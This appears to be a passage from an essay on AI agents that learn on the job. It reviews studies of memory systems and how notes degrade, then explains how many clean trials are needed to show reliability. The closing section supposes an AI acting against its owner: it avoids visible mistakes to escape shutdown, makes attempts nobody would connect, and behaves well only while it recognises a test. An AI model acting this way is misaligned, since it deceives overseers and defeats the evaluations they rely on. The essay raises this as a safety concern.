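One of the six domains was an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, in which some prices were in cents and others in dollars. An agent had to answer 40 questions and scored higher if it used fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agent had learned was now wrong.

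The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4 per cent on average. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory would score about 55 with that gain. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept its own notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with full history, and did equally well with one dedicated memory system. With another, it gained only 8.6 per cent and cost more than three times as much to run. The memory systems often did harm by storing false generalisations and keeping outdated information.

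Gains also depended heavily on the task. Claude Code captured 65 per cent of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, but no system learned much from a series of disease studies, where misleading correlations seem to have been a problem for all of them. Each run had only tens of problems, which favours keeping the full history, but a year of a factory's work would not fit in the context window.

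Memory matters most when a task is impossible without it. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, success on tasks that needed an earlier fact rose from zero to between 55 and 100 per cent. Memory helps less when the system could in principle work everything out afresh. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. The agents could always search the bank's policies, and after each failure one version also received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a note about it. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's average success from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent, a gain of about 20 per cent by the formula above. The researchers work for the company behind the memory system, but the result they report is modest. Although the tasks were identical each time, the agent still failed more than half of them after its notes had been corrected.

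*Continual Learning Exam* covers more realistic work, with 120 sequences of five linked assignments in 89 professional roles. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the sequences. The exam does not test the same systems without memory, so these figures measure general ability as much as learning. To pass an assignment, a system must also meet every requirement, and there are 27 on average. A system that met each one 97 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only 44 per cent of assignments.

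A model's memory can get worse over time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) let four models manage their own notes while they worked through a long series of visual puzzles.

| Accuracy | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
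| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The middle column shows the highest of several noisy scores, so luck exaggerates the decline somewhat. But scores also fell in a more controlled experiment. GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 33 puzzles and then attempted the same puzzles again. It averaged 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one round of note-taking and 38.5 per cent after ten.

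Most of the damage came from rewriting. Each time the model revised its notes, it dropped details, merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle or removed the conditions for applying a lesson, and the next revision built on the result. In another test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 per cent when it rewrote its notes in place, 64 per cent when it could only add and delete entries, and 76.6 per cent when it kept the original attempts and wrote no lessons. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) found a similar pattern on programming and engineering questions, where most memory methods helped on average but the early gains from many of them shrank over time.

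A record that was accurate when it was written can also do harm once the site has changed. *Experience Rot* (2026) set agents tasks that depended on an earlier one, and without that experience they succeeded only 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Valid experience made the tasks possible, but out-of-date experience was much less helpful, whether the agents kept it in the conversation, a file, a searchable store or a reusable program. The agents still remembered the earlier task, since their first attempt had the right content, such as the right participants, in at least 95 per cent of runs. At the factory, a note about the August delays should therefore carry a date, to give a later model a reason to check whether the supplier has improved.

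### Evidence that the learning worked

Suppose a factory robot learns to pack a new part from one video. Skild's robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after staff started filming, so learning to pack the part might take no longer. Before letting the robot work unsupervised, the owner wants evidence that it will fail at most once in a thousand attempts.

If the robot fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The owner can rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit of

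p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper aimed mainly at surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley, a Canadian statistician who described it in 1983. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 30 operations of a new kind without a death can rule out only death rates above 10 per cent.

| Reliability to support | Attempts without a failure | Time at 10 minutes each, day and night | Time at one a day |
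|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 5 hours | 1 month |
| 99% | 300 | 2 days | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 8 years |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 7 months | 82 years |

After 11 minutes of learning, the robot would need three weeks of continuous packing to support a claim of a 99.9 per cent success rate. If a person takes two minutes to check each result, the checking alone takes 100 hours. A system that learned faster would need just as many attempts to show the same success rate.

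The robot also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. If it fails once in 3,000 attempts on average, a third of the rate the owner allows, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. After one failure, the owner would need about 4,740 attempts in all, with no second failure. Showing that a robot falls short takes far fewer attempts. GEN-1.5 completed 59 per cent of its short tasks after one demonstration, and a robot with that success rate has a 79 per cent chance of failing at least once in three attempts.

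Ten identical robots could finish the test in about two days, but only if the attempts are independent. Some causes of failure, such as low winter sun shining into the camera, last all day. If that happened one day in a hundred, there would be an 81 per cent chance of not seeing it even in three weeks of packing.

When a system only has to judge something, it can be tested immediately on old records. A hospital could run a scan-reading system overnight on 3,000 past scans with known results, provided the system had not learned from those scans. This does not work for a robot, or for a system whose advice changes what happens next.

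A lower standard also reduces the testing needed, and people often set a low one. Mowshowitz says that accountants at a prestigious firm once forgot to include his city tax. If human accountants made a serious mistake in 5 per cent of returns, 60 clean returns would support the claim that an AI was no worse. But he expects society to demand vastly higher accuracy from AI, as it does from self-driving cars, and expects AI to achieve it. Even if AI does, demonstrating 99.9 per cent accuracy would take 3,000 clean returns.

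### When results from other sites count

The robot's maker may already have thousands of clean attempts from other factories. These count in full if the causes of failure are the same everywhere, as they might be for a slipping gripper or a worn motor. They count for much less if failures depend on the lighting, the boxes or what a particular customer accepts as properly packed.

The number of sites then matters as well as the number of attempts. If the robot has worked well at all 30 of 30 randomly chosen factories, up to 10 per cent of factories could still be unsuitable, by the rule of three. With five factories, the limit is about 45 per cent, even if the robot has packed a million parts there. Both figures assume that the new factory comes from the same population as those tested. A test such as FlowEval, which can detect that a site is unlike those a model was trained on, may help to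 check this.

Evidence from other sites can still make the local test much shorter. Suppose that at one factory in ten the robot fails in 5 per cent of attempts, and at the rest it fails once in 10,000 attempts. After 60 attempts without a failure at a new factory, the probability that it is one of the high-failure factories falls from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The expected failure rate is then about one in 2,800 attempts, so the test takes ten hours instead of three weeks.

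This works only because the bad factories in the example are obviously bad. A robot that fails an average of once in every 200 attempts at a factory would still pass the same test 74 per cent of the time.

### When the system keeps changing

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. A system that keeps learning breaks the second condition. Suppose it handles 100 cases a day and revises its notes every night. After 30 days it has handled 3,000 cases without a failure, but 30 slightly different versions handled them, and the version created by the latest revision hasn't handled any yet.

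The puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that revisions can make the system worse, so the old cases no longer count once it has been revised. If each revision has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the system is more likely than not to have acquired one after 69 revisions.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed. An update to the weights can alter any behaviour, and Tablan and colleagues list the new round of evaluation and safety checks after each update among its drawbacks. Notes also need some retesting. A note that one supplier closes in August mostly affects orders from that supplier, so a short test of those orders may be enough, but a note that urgent orders can skip an inspection could affect almost anything.

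Replacing the model changes both what the system can do and how it interprets the notes. Under the prosaic proposal, a new model would arrive about every 50 days. At a site with 50 cases a day, testing a model enough to support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability takes 60 days, so each model would be replaced before its testing was finished.

An owner can avoid this by freezing the system. It learns for a month, then stops. Staff test and use that fixed version while a copy keeps learning in the background. The evidence then applies to the version in use, but that version gradually falls behind if the site is changing.

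### Who can skip the proof

A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it lets a system act alone, so it must usually pay for the evidence, while a company that uses AI to sort photographs may not bother. How much evidence an organization wants depends mainly on how much a failure would harm that organization, and some can leave others to bear the harm.

For example, a criminal might use AI to attempt a different fraud against each of 10,000 companies. If the AI learns enough to succeed at one company in fifty, the criminal has 200 victims. The 9,800 failures may cost him almost nothing, so he has no reason to run 3,000 trials at any of the companies.

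An AI system acting against its owner's wishes would have no regulator to satisfy, but it might try hard to avoid failure, since one visible mistake could lead its owner to shut it down. A plan with 50 steps that each worked 99 per cent of the time would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. The system also could not easily rehearse in the open. It might therefore wait and learn more before acting. But it might act on much weaker evidence if it expected its owner to replace it soon, or if it could make many attempts that nobody would connect to each other.

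This matters for Hugh-Jones's hope that AI will spread slowly enough for society to respond. If hospitals adopt AI slowly because they insist on proof, we can infer little from their pace about how fast the same AI could act for someone who doesn't require it. A government at war or a company losing to a rival could also drop the requirement.

Careful testing at the first sites gives some protection, mainly against accidental failures. The rule of three assumes that the system will behave the same way after the test as during it, but a system that recognised the test could pack 3,000 parts perfectly and then behave differently.
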